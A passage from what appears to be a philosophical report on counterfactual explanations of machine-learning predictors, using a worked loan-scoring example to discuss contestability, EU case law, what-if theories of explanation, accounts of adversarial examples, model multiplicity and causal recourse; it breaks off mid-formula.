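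This seems to be the most promising version of the view that context matters, because it makes definite claims about how. But accepting it means granting much of what Räz wants, since context ranks the causes but people's interests don't determine what is a cause. The examples also assume that the speaker knows all the facts and only wants to help. A bank that has to explain a refusal may not want to help the applicant challenge it.

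### Contesting a decision and obtaining a better one

Someone who has been refused a bank loan may want to get the loan next time or to have the refusal overturned. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that these purposes require different information. Recourse is the ability to obtain a better decision in the future. It assumes a cooperative setting in which the person accepts the decision as unproblematic. They define contestability as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked, reviewed or corrected. It concerns a past decision, and the two sides are adversaries.

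Suppose the bank adds 12 points to the score of every male applicant, and our applicant is a woman. A man with her figures would score −10 + 12 = 2 and get the loan. This flip gives her excellent grounds for a complaint but no useful advice, while the flip with a debt of 10 does the opposite. Huang and Grote expect this pattern to be common, since the features that decision-makers aren't allowed to use, such as race or age, tend to be hard to change.

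A search for the smallest change could easily miss the flip that someone needs to contest a decision. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, whom a company would have hired if he had one more year of experience. It would also have hired him if he were white, though this is a larger change under the chosen distance measure. They argue that he should be able to use the larger change to challenge the decision. They propose that a flip is relevant to contesting a decision if the altered feature is inadmissible and the decision depends on it robustly enough to trigger a review.

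*Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) makes a related point using the example of a bank loan. A person asks for an explanation when her beliefs didn't lead her to expect the prediction. A complete local explanation may contain too many counterfactuals for her to grasp, so someone has to select the ones that resolve her puzzle. But an explanation that resolves it can still mislead her. Under one of the fairness constraints the paper considers, a bank would have to reveal that she would have gotten the loan with the same salary if she had been white.

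Ruling out discrimination in this way takes many tests, because combinations of features have to be checked as well as single ones. In an example from Huang and Grote, a company would have rejected the applicant if only her race or only her sex had been different, but not if both had been. With three yes-or-no features there are 7 combinations to check, and with ten there are 1,023. A company that chooses which changes to test can also leave out the embarrassing ones. Huang and Grote suggest that people should be able to query the model several times with changes of their own choosing, with help from a case worker. The number of queries would have to be limited, because too many could reveal private data or let someone reconstruct the model.

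Some grounds for complaint have little to do with which changes would flip a prediction. If a bank has recorded someone's debts wrongly, a counterfactual would reveal the mistake only by luck, and showing her the record would be easier. In another case, a model predicts that a vegan named Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, but would not have predicted this if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the pattern is reasonable in general. But Yaojun has thalassemia, and patients with this condition tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual helps him see what the model relies on, but he needs medical knowledge to argue that the prediction is probably wrong.

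### The Court of Justice on varied data

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide what people in this position should receive. The case concerns an Austrian woman whom the court calls CK. A mobile phone operator refused her a contract that would have cost €10 a month because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough.

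The General Data Protection Regulation gives people in her position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and a separate right to contest the decision. The company had told CK her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court found this insufficient in 2019. When CK tried to have that ruling enforced, an expert appointed by a Viennese court listed the minimum she should receive. The list included the data behind each factor (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the formula, her value for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this information, the company should also supply scores from the six months before and after hers.

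According to its press release on the judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. To make this intelligible, it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result. Communicating only an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The heading of the German version, *Automatisierte Bonitätsbeurteilung* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), adds that the explanation must let the person understand and contest the decision.

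The Court thus recommends something like an answer to the flip question, but its wording does not require one in every case. Its remark about algorithms fits Räz's view that laypeople and experts may need different answers to the same question. The Court's phrase about varied data does not specify which data to vary. A company could tell CK that a different address would have changed the result and not mention her sex. If Huang and Grote are right, such an answer might be accurate but not help her contest the decision.

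### Does purpose change the relevant facts or only the question?

Purpose clearly affects which facts are worth having. One can describe each case as a change of question:

| Purpose | Question | What settles the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Get the loan next time | Which changes that I could make would lead to approval? | F near the applicant, and what she is able to change |
| Show discrimination | Would a man with my figures have been approved? | F at an input that differs only in sex |
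| Correct a mistake | Which figures did the bank enter? | The input |
| Show that the model is wrong about me | Does the pattern behind this prediction hold in my case? | The pattern in F, and facts about the person and the world |

Described like this, the cases don't support radical context dependence. To make her complaint, the applicant needs to know whether the law allows a bank to consider her sex. She doesn't need to know this to find out what F would have predicted for a man. Huang and Grote say that legal and social standards determine which evidence is compelling, but this too concerns what she can achieve with an answer, not whether the answer is correct.

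Pragmatists can object that this defence is too easy. If every difference in the relevant facts counts as a difference in the question, no example could show that context matters in any other way. A fair test has to hold something fixed, most obviously the wording. All four people in the table might ask, "Why did the bank refuse me?", and all mean "rather than approve me", but they need different kinds of facts. Van Fraassen seems to be right about this question, and Räz can avoid that conclusion only by saying that the four are asking different questions in the same words.

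The question "Which inputs close to mine would F approve?" does better on the same test. The asker's purpose can still affect what counts as close. A woman who suspects discrimination may regard a man with the same figures as the closest possible case, while someone who wants advice may not count him as close. Purpose can therefore change which inputs belong in the answer, but F's predictions still determine which of the close inputs are flips.

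## The view that the boundary must itself be explained by the model's structure

Suppose the bank tells our applicant, who earns 40 and owes 15, that it would have approved the application if the debt had been 10. The applicant can still ask why the boundary lies there. On the third view, no one has explained the refusal until they answer that question. Naming a flip reports where the boundary lies, while an explanation has to show what the prediction depends on and why the boundary lies where it does. A general description of F may be enough to show what the prediction depends on, but explaining the boundary's location requires examining the model, its training and its data.

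### Explanations as answers to what-if questions

The philosopher James Woodward argued in 2003 that we explain an outcome by showing what would have happened if things had been different. Such an explanation combines a generalisation, which relates changes in one variable to changes in another, with a statement of the first variable's actual value. The generalisation must be at least roughly true, yield the actual outcome for the actual value, and correctly yield a different outcome for at least one other value. Several philosophers have applied Woodward's theory to machine learning, including Buijsman, who returns to it in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics* (2026).

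For the loan, the generalisation could be that the bank approves anyone whose income is at least 20 more than twice their debt. An applicant with an income of 40 would then be refused with a debt of 15 and approved with a debt of 10. The statement that a debt of 10 would have been enough contains no generalisation, and it helps the applicant only because people supply one themselves, such as "this bank prefers people with less debt". When they can't, a true counterfactual explains very little. Suppose a network would have classified a photo of a dog as a teapot if several thousand pixels had been slightly brighter or darker. Nobody could work out from this what the network would do with the next photo.

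Even a rule can be too narrow. In the experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, each rule covered only a single decision, which may be why the rules didn't help people predict the system's advice.

Defenders of the what-if theory call an explanation deeper if it correctly answers more what-if questions. Abstraction can add depth. If a pigeon pecks at anything red and someone shows it a scarlet card, "because the card was red" explains the peck better than "because it was scarlet", since it also covers crimson cards. But "because the card was stimulating" is too abstract if food and tickling also count as stimulating, since they made no difference to this peck. Accuracy and scope also add depth, and scope can extend to other models. For example, an image classifier may recognise a fish called the tench by the fingers in the picture, because anglers usually hold up their tench for the camera.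 The same kind of explanation works for any model that picks up an irrelevant pattern in its training data.

By these standards, a table listing every possible applicant with the bank's prediction would be perfectly accurate but shallow, because it uses no abstract variables and applies to no other bank. A deeper explanation might be that heavily indebted borrowers in the bank's records often failed to repay, so almost any model trained on those records would count debt against an applicant. This explanation has wider scope and draws on facts outside F, but it doesn't tell our applicant whether a debt of 11 would have been low enough. Since it doesn't help find the nearby flips, its depth isn't clearly an argument against Räz.

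### Whether flips identify causes

Woodward also counts one variable as a direct cause of another, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some change to the first would change the second while all the others stay fixed. The flip at (40, 10) changes only the debt, so debt counts as a cause of the refusal. If a flip changes several inputs at once, one can treat them as a single combined variable, which then also counts as a cause. Every flip therefore gives some information about what caused the prediction.

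A list of close flips can still leave out causes. An income of 50 would also have led to approval, so income is a cause too, but this flip is 10 away under the adding-up rule. Every flip in the ball of radius 6 has a lower debt, so none shows that more income alone would have been enough. Finding such causes requires looking at more of F, further from the applicant, but not looking inside M.

### Causal or mathematical explanation

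Buijsman now argues that, strictly speaking, it is a mistake to speak of causes in a machine learning system. One reason he gives is that people who want such a system explained want to understand the function it approximates, and functions are mathematical objects. The other is that software is an abstract specification, distinct from any computer that runs it. If a faulty memory chip led one of the bank's computers to approve our applicant, we would say that the computer had malfunctioned, not that F had changed.

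He keeps the what-if theory but replaces causation with a broader notion of dependence, in which the output depends on the input and the function depends on the training data and procedure. He illustrates the function's dependence on training data with face recognition systems that were much less accurate for people with darker skin. Their training data consisted mainly of lighter-skinned faces, and the gap shrank considerably once developers made the data more representative.

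Without causes, however, it is harder to say why explanations run in only one direction. Given 40 − 2·15 − 20 = −10, one can calculate the debt from the income and the score as easily as the score from the income and the debt, but the score doesn't explain the debt. Some philosophers reply that many inputs could have produced another output, so there is no definite answer to what the input would have been. Buijsman objects that methods for finding counterfactuals do return a single closest input once someone has chosen a distance measure. He instead looks for the direction in the order of the steps, since developers need data before they can train a model, and a program has to read an input before it can calculate an output.

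This solution doesn't cover explanations that have no earlier and later steps. For example, a theorem shows that, apart from special cases, no classifier can satisfy three common statistical definitions of fairness at once, which explains why developers keep facing a trade-off between them. Buijsman accepts that the direction of explanation can have different sources in different cases.

This dispute matters little for the flip question, because the same inputs would change the prediction whether the dependence is causal or mathematical, as long as the hardware works. It matters more for the claim that M's structure explains the boundary. If M is a mathematical object, its structure explains the boundary the way a calculation explains its result, and different calculations can have the same result.

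### Two models with one predictor

Räz has a scheme for keeping such explanations apart. He classifies them by the part of machine learning that someone wants to explain and the part they draw on to explain it. The parts are the system in the world, the data, F, M and the training procedure, O. Three of his types look like this in the loan example:

| Drawing on | To explain | In the loan example |
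|---|---|---|
| M | One prediction | The parameters 1, −2 and −20 turn an income of 40 and a debt of 15 into a refusal |
| F and new inputs | F | Trying out invented applicants shows that the limit for debt rises with income |
| M and O | F | Training set the weight on debt at −2, which fixed the slope of the line |

An explanation's type shows what resources a person needs to give it, but doesn't determine the explanation itself. Someone who can inspect the finished model but doesn't know how the developers trained it can't give an explanation of the last type. Räz's example of that type is the information bottleneck method, which examines the phases of a network's training to find out why the network does well on new cases. He classes this separately from explanations that draw only on F.

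To see how far M and F can come apart, let s be the bank's score, x1 − 2·x2 − 20, and let ReLU(t) be the larger of t and 0, a function common in neural networks. One model computes s directly. Another has two internal units, which compute ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s), and subtracts the second from the first:

score = ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s)

For our applicant, s is −10, so the second model calculates 0 − 10 = −10. With a debt of 5, s would be 10 and the model would calculate 10 − 0 = 10. The two models give every applicant the same score, so they have the same predictor, boundary and flips.

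Only one of the two models has units for ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s), since the other computes s directly. If an engineer holds the ReLU(−s) unit at 0, the score can never be negative and the bank approves everyone. If the engineer instead holds the ReLU(s) unit at 0, no prediction changes, because applicants who used to score above 0 now score exactly 0, which is still enough for approval. What-if questions about the interior therefore have different answers for the two models, even though those about the applicant have the same answers.

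A defender of the third view can accept this and say that the same boundary has a different explanation in each model, just as one clock's hands move because of a spring and another's because of a battery. But the what-if theory doesn't clearly support this response, because the prediction changes when s crosses 0, however the model computes s. The two units matter to an engineer who wants to alter the model, but for the applicant's purposes they seem to be a detail that an explanation is better without, like the exact shade of the pigeon's card.

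### Why a boundary can lie so close

The third view is most attractive when a flip is baffling. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered enough to change the classifier's prediction, but so slightly that a human would still classify it correctly. The example belongs in the answer to the flip question by any measure on which the change is small. But someone who learns that an invisible change to a photo would switch the prediction from "dog" to "teapot" will also want to know why the boundary lies so close to an ordinary photo. According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), researchers still have no consensus on why adversarial examples exist.

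Ian Goodfellow and colleagues put forward the oldest of three accounts in 2015, which is that networks are too linear in spaces with very many dimensions. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Moving each input by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per input, or 1 in total. An image whose score is 0.5 below the boundary would cross it, although no pixel has changed by more than 0.01. Changes of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by only about 0.01. In the loan model, which has two inputs, moving each by 0.01 can shift the score by at most 0.03.

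This arithmetic is certain for a linear score, but it is less clear how well it describes deep networks, whose boundaries bend. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* also attributes adversarial examples to high dimensionality, but of "machine perceptual manifolds", roughly the regions of inputs that a machine perceives as one kind of thing. If so, eliminating adversarial examples might require lowering the dimensionality of these regions, and making networks less linear would not necessarily be enough.

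According to the second account, the cause is in the data. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that images contain non-robust features, patterns that people can't perceive but that predict the correct class well. A tiny change can erase or reverse such a pattern. They altered images so that a network misclassified them, labelled each one with the class the network had wrongly predicted, and trained a new network on them. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new network did well on unaltered images with correct labels, so it must have learned patterns from the alterations that also occur in ordinary images.

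Recent work supports the existence of non-robust features but limits what they explain. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that exploit these features from adversarial "bugs", which don't directly use them and which the 2019 theory doesn't address. *Natural Jammers* (2026) presents a set of ordinary, unaltered test images on which standard networks do worse than networks trained to resist adversarial changes. The proposed reason is that non-robust features mislead the standard networks. If so, these features can cause errors without any attack and aren't always the useful signals that the 2019 theory describes.

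The third account concerns the inside of the network. Networks can represent more features than they have internal dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features then can't all have directions at right angles to each other, so they interfere. For example, if three features share a plane at angles of 120 degrees, activating one of them with strength 1 changes the reading of each of the others by −0.5. In general, the reading of feature j is

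reading of j = a_j + Σ a_i·(v_j · v_i), summed over all other features i

where a_i is the strength of feature i, and v_j · v_i measures how far the directions of two features overlap. On ordinary inputs few features are active, so the sum stays small. But a change that activates 100 other features by 0.1 each, when each overlaps with j by 0.1, adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading. As in the linear account, many negligible effects add up, but here they add up because of how the network stores its features.

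Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial inputs. They used small networks that squeeze 100 features through 20 internal units and then reconstruct them. Rarer features lead to more superposition, so they varied the amount by changing how often features occurred. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, apart from a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. They then trained networks partly on adversarial inputs. These networks became more robust and had less superposition than the standard networks, which showed about twice as much interference on average.

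The evidence for real networks is weaker. Gorton and Lewis found that the internal activity of more robust versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, was easier to break down into separate features, which suggests less superposition. This measure is indirect, and they had no way to change the superposition in a real network to see whether its robustness would change too. They think superposition could be the main cause of adversarial examples, but they don't claim to have shown this.

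Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived which small change should do the most damage in a simple linear network with fewer internal dimensions than classes, and compared it with the changes a standard attack found. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one, the match was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. The account also explains why an adversarial example for one network often works on another. As the arrangement of features in different networks became more alike, the share of attacks that carried over rose from 5% to 98%. Image classifiers with an artificially narrow layer also showed the predicted patterns. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, and that their account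 complements other explanations.

The accounts may describe parts of one process. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that networks trained on adversarial inputs drop non-robust features, and that this reduces superposition. The suggested reason is that these features raise error under attack and interfere heavily with others. This explanation is still a hypothesis, but it would connect the patterns in the data with the crowding inside the network.

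Of the three accounts, only superposition explains the boundary by the model's internal structure. Non-robust features are facts about the data. The linear account is that the boundary is nearly flat and tilts slightly towards thousands of inputs at once, which is a fact about F, so it doesn't need M. Whichever account is right, the set of flips is the same. Knowing the model's interior helps answer other what-if questions, such as whether the same change would also fool a different network.

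### Equally accurate models with different boundaries

Model multiplicity shows that we can't explain the boundary's position simply by saying that it lies where it best separates people who repay from people who don't. Suppose the bank had used the formula x1 − x2 − 30 and approved at 0 or above. Our applicant would have scored −5 and still been refused. If none of the bank's past applicants fell between the two lines, both formulas would make the same predictions for all of them and so be equally accurate on the bank's records. But an applicant with a debt of 15 would need an income of 45 under the new formula and 50 under the old one.

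Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, study this problem for people who want to know how to get a better decision. They define the Rashomon set as all parameter settings θ for which

L(θ) ≤ L(θ̂) + ε

where L is the quantity that training minimises, θ̂ is the best setting and ε is a small tolerance. Small changes in the data, or in the penalty that training puts on large parameters, can lead to very different models within this set. A bank that retrains its model may then refuse someone who has done exactly what the old model required.

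Their method looks for the closest input that even the least favourable model in the set would approve. It approximates the set by an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in the space of parameters. For a linear score and an approval threshold t, an altered input x passes if

θ̂·x − √(2ε · xᵀH⁻¹x) ≥ t

The first term is the score from the best model. The square root is a safety margin, and H describes how steeply L rises as the parameters move away from their best values. The margin is large when the data poorly determine the weights that matter for x. The guarantee holds for every model in the ellipsoid, but the ellipsoid only approximates the real set.

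In the loan example, an income of 50 would satisfy both formulas, while an income of 45 would satisfy only the new one. An applicant who expects the bank to retrain its model has good reason to prefer 50. But this applicant is asking what a family of models would do, and F alone is not enough to answer that. The flip question keeps the predictor fixed, so an income of 45 correctly counts as a flip for one bank and not for the other.

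Multiplicity also affects what can explain the boundary. Accuracy can't explain why the bank uses the line x1 = 2·x2 + 20 rather than x1 = x2 + 30, because both lines are equally accurate. The reason might be the penalty on large weights, the random starting point of the training, or a developer's preference. These are facts about O and about people's choices, which M's structure would not reveal, because its parameters show only which line the bank uses.

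### Why the predictor is as it is

Defenders of Räz's position can reply that all these facts answer the further question of why F has this boundary. For instance, researchers can reliably produce adversarial examples, although they disagree about what causes them.

If the third view required an explanation of the boundary before the boundary could explain anything, it would also rule out too many explanations. The parameters would explain the boundary only once someone had explained the parameters by the training, the training by the developers' decisions, and so on without end. We don't normally require this. For example, we accept that a thrown rock explains a broken window even if nobody knows why someone threw it.

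The demand for a generalisation is harder to dismiss, because it concerns whether a flip explains anything at all. A single flip often fails to meet this demand. But the required generalisation describes how predictions change with inputs, so it is a fact about F and fits what Räz calls further information about the predictor. The complete set of flips within a ball comes close to providing it, since it includes every combination of small changes that would change the prediction.

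## The view that facts about the data and the world belong in the answer

On the fourth view, an answer has to include facts about the data and the world, because a complete and correct list of nearby flips can still leave a refused applicant badly informed. Suppose the bank gives an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 the whole list. The applicant can't tell from it whether anyone with the altered figures exists, whether earning more would also change the debt, or whether people with the altered figures actually repay their loans.

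The proof that only F's predictions inside the ball matter held the distance fixed and varied the predictor. The best argument for this view instead holds the predictor fixed and varies the world. Suppose two applicants, Ana and Ben, both earn $40,000 and owe $15,000. Ana's debt falls by $500 whenever her income rises by $1,000, while Ben's debt stays the same whatever he earns. They face the same boundary and get the same list of flips, but Ana needs a raise of $5,000 to get the loan and Ben needs a raise of $10,000. Even a complete description of F could not reveal this difference.

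### Assumptions behind a suggested change

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that it helps people to hear which features they should change only if four assumptions hold:

1. A change in a feature clearly corresponds to an action in the real world.
2. One can put different features on a common scale by looking only at how their values are distributed in the training data.
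3. One can explain a decision without regard to decisions in other areas of the person's life.
4. The model is stable over time, monotonic (so that, for example, more income never hurts) and limited to two outcomes.

Some of these assumptions are about F itself. If the bank refused incomes between 52 and 55, an applicant who aimed for 50 and reached 53 would be refused, but that gap would be a fact about F. Stability concerns which predictor the bank will use next year. Only the assumptions about actions and about the rest of a person's life clearly involve facts beyond any predictor.

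In their main example, a lender considers income and length of employment. A refused applicant is told that a higher income would have been enough and finds a better-paid job. But changing jobs shortens the length of employment, so the lender may refuse again. If the applicant waits for a raise instead, both figures go up, so a smaller raise than the explanation mentioned may be enough. Similarly, in the loan model, if a job pays 10 more but requires a car loan of 6, the applicant ends up with an income of 50 and a debt of 21. The score is then 50 − 42 − 20 = −12, which is worse than before.

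### Whether real cases resemble the altered input

American credit law already has explanations that compare an applicant with other people. Lenders must give the main reasons for a refusal, and the official commentary on the rules suggests two ways to identify them. One way is to find the factor on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed. Barocas and colleagues point out that neither method uses the decision boundary as the point of comparison, and that it isn't clear whether lenders use either one.

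Suppose the people who only just got a loan from our bank have an average income of 60 and an average debt of 20, which give them 60 points for income and −40 for debt. The applicant gets 40 points for income, 20 below their average, and −30 for debt, 10 above their average. Income would therefore be the main reason for the refusal, although the closest flip has a lower debt and the same income. Both statements are correct, but the one about income depends on who else applied, so it could change even if F didn't.

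A more common reason to look at other cases is to check whether an input has data support, meaning that real cases resemble it. If the bank also considered age and years of employment, a flip might describe a 25-year-old who has had the same job for 20 years. F gives a prediction for this input, but no such person will ever apply.

The study of classifier heads by Gemou and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to separate data support from the position of the boundary. They used five datasets: simple shapes, handwritten digits, chest X-rays, film reviews, and film posters with plot summaries. For each encoder or pair of encoders, they trained several linear heads that differed only in their random starting values.

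They then ran the same search on every head. The search starts from the encoder's list of numbers for an example and moves in steps that raise the score of the runner-up class, staying within a fixed distance of the starting point. It stops when the prediction changes or after a fixed number of steps. The success rate is the share of examples whose prediction changes. The table shows how far apart the heads were, in percentage points, for five of the 23 combinations of data and encoder.

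| Data and encoder | Range of accuracy | Range of search success |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, BERT | 0 | 33 |
| Handwritten digits, ViT | 1 | 22 |
| Chest X-rays, ViT | 0 | 6 |
| Chest X-rays, DINOv2 | 14 | 36 |
| Posters and summaries, ViT with RoBERTa | 2 | 59 |

In 22 of the 23 combinations, accuracy varied by at most 3 points, while the median range of search success was 22 points.

To explain these differences, Gemou and colleagues estimated each example's distance from the boundary, and used its distance from the 20th nearest example of the runner-up class as a measure of data support. They also changed the boundary by varying the penalty on large weights. The further the boundary was from the examples on average, the less often the search succeeded, though accuracy hardly changed. Distance from the boundary predicted the search results much better than accuracy did, and adding data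 support improved the predictions further.

Gemou and colleagues varied the heads but never varied the data while keeping a head fixed, so their evidence about the boundary is stronger than their evidence about data support. Data support can't affect whether there is a flip within a given distance, since that depends only on the predictor. But data support may help predict how a particular search will turn out. It also determines which flips are near real examples of the new class, and Gemou and colleagues counted these "supported" flips separately.

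The success rate isn't purely a fact about the predictor, either. Each step's length is proportional to the head's weights, so doubling all of a head's parameters leaves its predictions the same but makes the steps twice as long. The search could then succeed within the permitted number of steps where it would fail with the original head. Gemou and colleagues found that the ranking of models stayed broadly the same when they changed the search settings, but step size was one of the settings that mattered more. They also searched among the encoder's outputs, where a flip may not correspond to any possible image or text.

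### Closest and plausible counterfactuals in a feeding game

If realistic flips make better explanations, people should learn more from them. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) tested this with an online game in which players fed a pack of aliens up to six leaves from each of five kinds of plants. A good combination made the pack grow and a bad one made it shrink, but players weren't told which plants mattered. They fed the aliens 12 times, and after every second feeding they learned which choices would have led to a better result.

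Kuhl and colleagues recruited 100 people and analysed the results of 74 after removing those who had rushed or not paid attention. Of these, 40 were in the group that received the closest counterfactuals and 34 were in the group that received "plausible" ones, which had to come from the data the researchers had used to train the model behind the game.

They expected the plausible group to do better, but the closest group ended up with larger packs. The difference between the groups depended on the round (p = 0.017) and was significant only in the last two, where it was 0.69 and 1.10 standard deviations. The average difference over the whole game was not significant (p = 0.112). The groups didn't differ significantly in how well they could name the relevant plants afterwards, or in how useful they found the feedback.

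This is some evidence against the assumption that realistic counterfactuals are always more helpful, but it has little bearing on loans. The players knew nothing about what aliens eat, so no combination could seem more realistic to them than another. The training data were also sampled from a set that contained every combination equally often, so combinations missing from the sample were no less realistic than those in it. The restriction mainly made the counterfactuals less similar to what the players had chosen. A refused borrower knows a lot about incomes and debts, and might well dismiss a flip that describes an impossible person.

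### How a raise can change the debt

Causal relations between features make a clearer difference. If Ana gets a raise of r, her income becomes 40 + r and her debt becomes 15 − 0.5·r, so her score is

(40 + r) − 2·(15 − 0.5·r) − 20 = 2·r − 10

This reaches 0 at a raise of 5, which gives her an income of 45 and a debt of 12.5. If she knew only F and looked for a change in income alone, she would conclude that she needed a raise of 10, as Ben does.

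The input (45, 12.5) is a flip for both of them, at a distance of 7.5 under the adding-up rule, so any list that extends that far correctly includes it. Ana would make a mistake only if she assumed that her debt would stay the same while her income rose, and she could not discover that mistake from F.

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) concludes that the nearest counterfactual shows people where they need to get to but not how to get there. It proposes looking instead for the smallest *intervention*, meaning the smallest set of actions that leads to the desired decision once their effects are taken into account. Time can matter too. In an example from *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020), a woman works for years to reach the salary mentioned in a bank's explanation, but the bank refuses her again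 because she is now too old.

### Tracing a change back to earlier conditions

There are also different ways to work out what else would have been different if Ana's debt had been 10. On the standard account, an intervention sets the debt to 10 and overrides whatever normally determines it, so her income stays at 40. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen and Mohamed, 2022) gave a general formal account of the alternative. A backtracking counterfactual keeps all causal laws intact and traces the difference back to earlier conditions, so if Ana's debt had been lower, this may have been partly because she had been earning more.

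Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, developed a practical method for doing this with complex data such as images. In one of their data sets, handwritten digits with thicker strokes also tend to be brighter. When they ask how a digit would look if it were brighter, the method makes it thicker as well. Each feature has a background condition u, which covers everything that affects the feature apart from the other features in the model. To find the single most likely counterfactual, the method minimises

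Σ d_i(u′_i, u_i)

where u′_i is the altered condition and d_i measures how far it is from the actual one. The result has to obey the causal laws and include the change that someone is asking about.

For Ana, the causal law is debt = b − 0.5·income, where b covers everything else that affects her debt. Since she earns 40 and owes 15, b is 35. If we measure distance by adding up squared changes, the smallest change in income and b that gets her approved raises her income to 42.5 and lowers b to 32.5. Her debt is then 32.5 − 21.25 = 11.25, and her score is 42.5 − 22.5 − 20 = 0. If we apply the same measure directly to income and debt, as ordinary counterfactual explanations do, the closest flip is an income of 42 and a debt of 11, which also gives a score of 0. For Ben, b is his debt, so the two methods agree. Kladny and colleagues accordingly describe their method as a more general form of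 the one by Wachter and colleagues.

Backtracking may fit how people think about the past, and von Kügelgen and Mohamed mention ample evidence that people do backtrack. It seems less suitable for advice. Ana can't change the conditions that led to her debt, but she can pay some of it off, which wouldn't raise her income.

### Changing the prediction without changing the outcome

The bank wants to know whether an applicant will repay, and F's prediction is an estimate of that. Suppose Ana borrows 5 from her brother, pays off part of her bank debt with it, and tells nobody. Her recorded debt is now 10 and the bank approves the loan, but she is no more likely to repay it than before.

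König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish acceptance, a change in the model's decision, from improvement, a change in the real state of affairs. In their example, a hospital uses a model to predict which visitors have Covid. A visitor who takes cough drops may get a more favorable prediction but is just as infectious. Even the interventions of Karimi and colleagues can lead to advice like taking cough drops, because they account for how features affect one another but not for how features affect the true outcome.

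König and colleagues compared counterfactual explanations, causal advice aimed at acceptance, and advice aimed at improvement on four artificial or partly artificial data sets, with 10 runs of 200 people each. In the three sets where people could fool the predictor, the first two methods led to improvement rates close to zero. In one of these sets, an employer predicts programming skill from facts such as a degree and from activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The first two methods advised applicants only to polish their GitHub profiles, while the improvement-focused method advised them to get a degree or gain experience. This took more effort, but the advice still worked when another model trained on the same data made the decision, whereas advice aimed at acceptance often failed.

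These results assume that the researchers know the causal relations correctly, which König and colleagues admit is rare in practice. Their method looks for the cheapest action a that satisfies

P(Y = 1 | do(a), x) ≥ γ

where Y is the true outcome, do(a) means that the person carries out the action, x is the person's original input, and γ is the required probability of success. F doesn't appear in this condition at all. It returns only when someone asks whether the bank will recognise the improvement. If the predictor's average score after the action equals the probability of improvement, and the bank approves scores above t, then the probability of approval is at least (γ − t)/(1 − t). With γ at 0.95 and t at 0.5, for example, it is at least 0.9.

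Advice that fools a predictor can also lead to changes in the predictor. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, mention people who open dummy credit card accounts to improve their credit scores. When enough people do this, the score predicts repayment less well and the lender has to retrain its model, after which the old advice may no longer work. Avasarala and colleagues look for a stable model, meaning one the lender would get again if it retrained on people who had followed that model's advice. They prove that, under certain assumptions, repeated retraining comes close to such a model if people don't respond too strongly to the advice.

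### Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples

The true outcome also matters for distinguishing explanations from attacks. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identified conditions under which the methods for finding counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent. Browne and Swift consider the two formally equivalent in *Semantics and explanation* (2020). In their view, counterfactual explanations seem to explain more because they use features that mean something to people, such as income, rather than single pixels.

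Freiesleben disagrees. He uses "alternative" for an input that gets a different prediction, which is a flip in this report's terms. A counterfactual is an alternative at the smallest possible distance. An adversarial example only has to be within some chosen distance, but the model must also misclassify it.

His thought experiment is about a perfect image classifier, which gives the correct label to every image that has one. If we search the images it labels as 9s for the one closest to a given 3, we will find an actual 9 that looks a lot like the 3. This image is a counterfactual, but it can't be an adversarial example because the classifier is right about it. The argument seems to show that the two concepts aren't identical, but it doesn't show that the *methods* differ, since the same search would find the 9 whether or not the classifier was perfect.

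F alone doesn't determine which flips are adversarial, since the same flip may be an error in one world and correct in another. The distinction is harder to apply to loans than to images. A person can look at a picture and see that it shows a 3, but the true label of an imagined applicant is whether that person would have repaid, which nobody can observe.

### Do these facts only change the question?

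A defender of Räz can accept everything so far and reply that outside facts only change which question someone is asking. The question has a distance d and a radius r, and one can add a set P of permitted inputs. The answer is then

A(F) = { z : d(x, z) ≤ r, z is in P, and F(z) = 1 }

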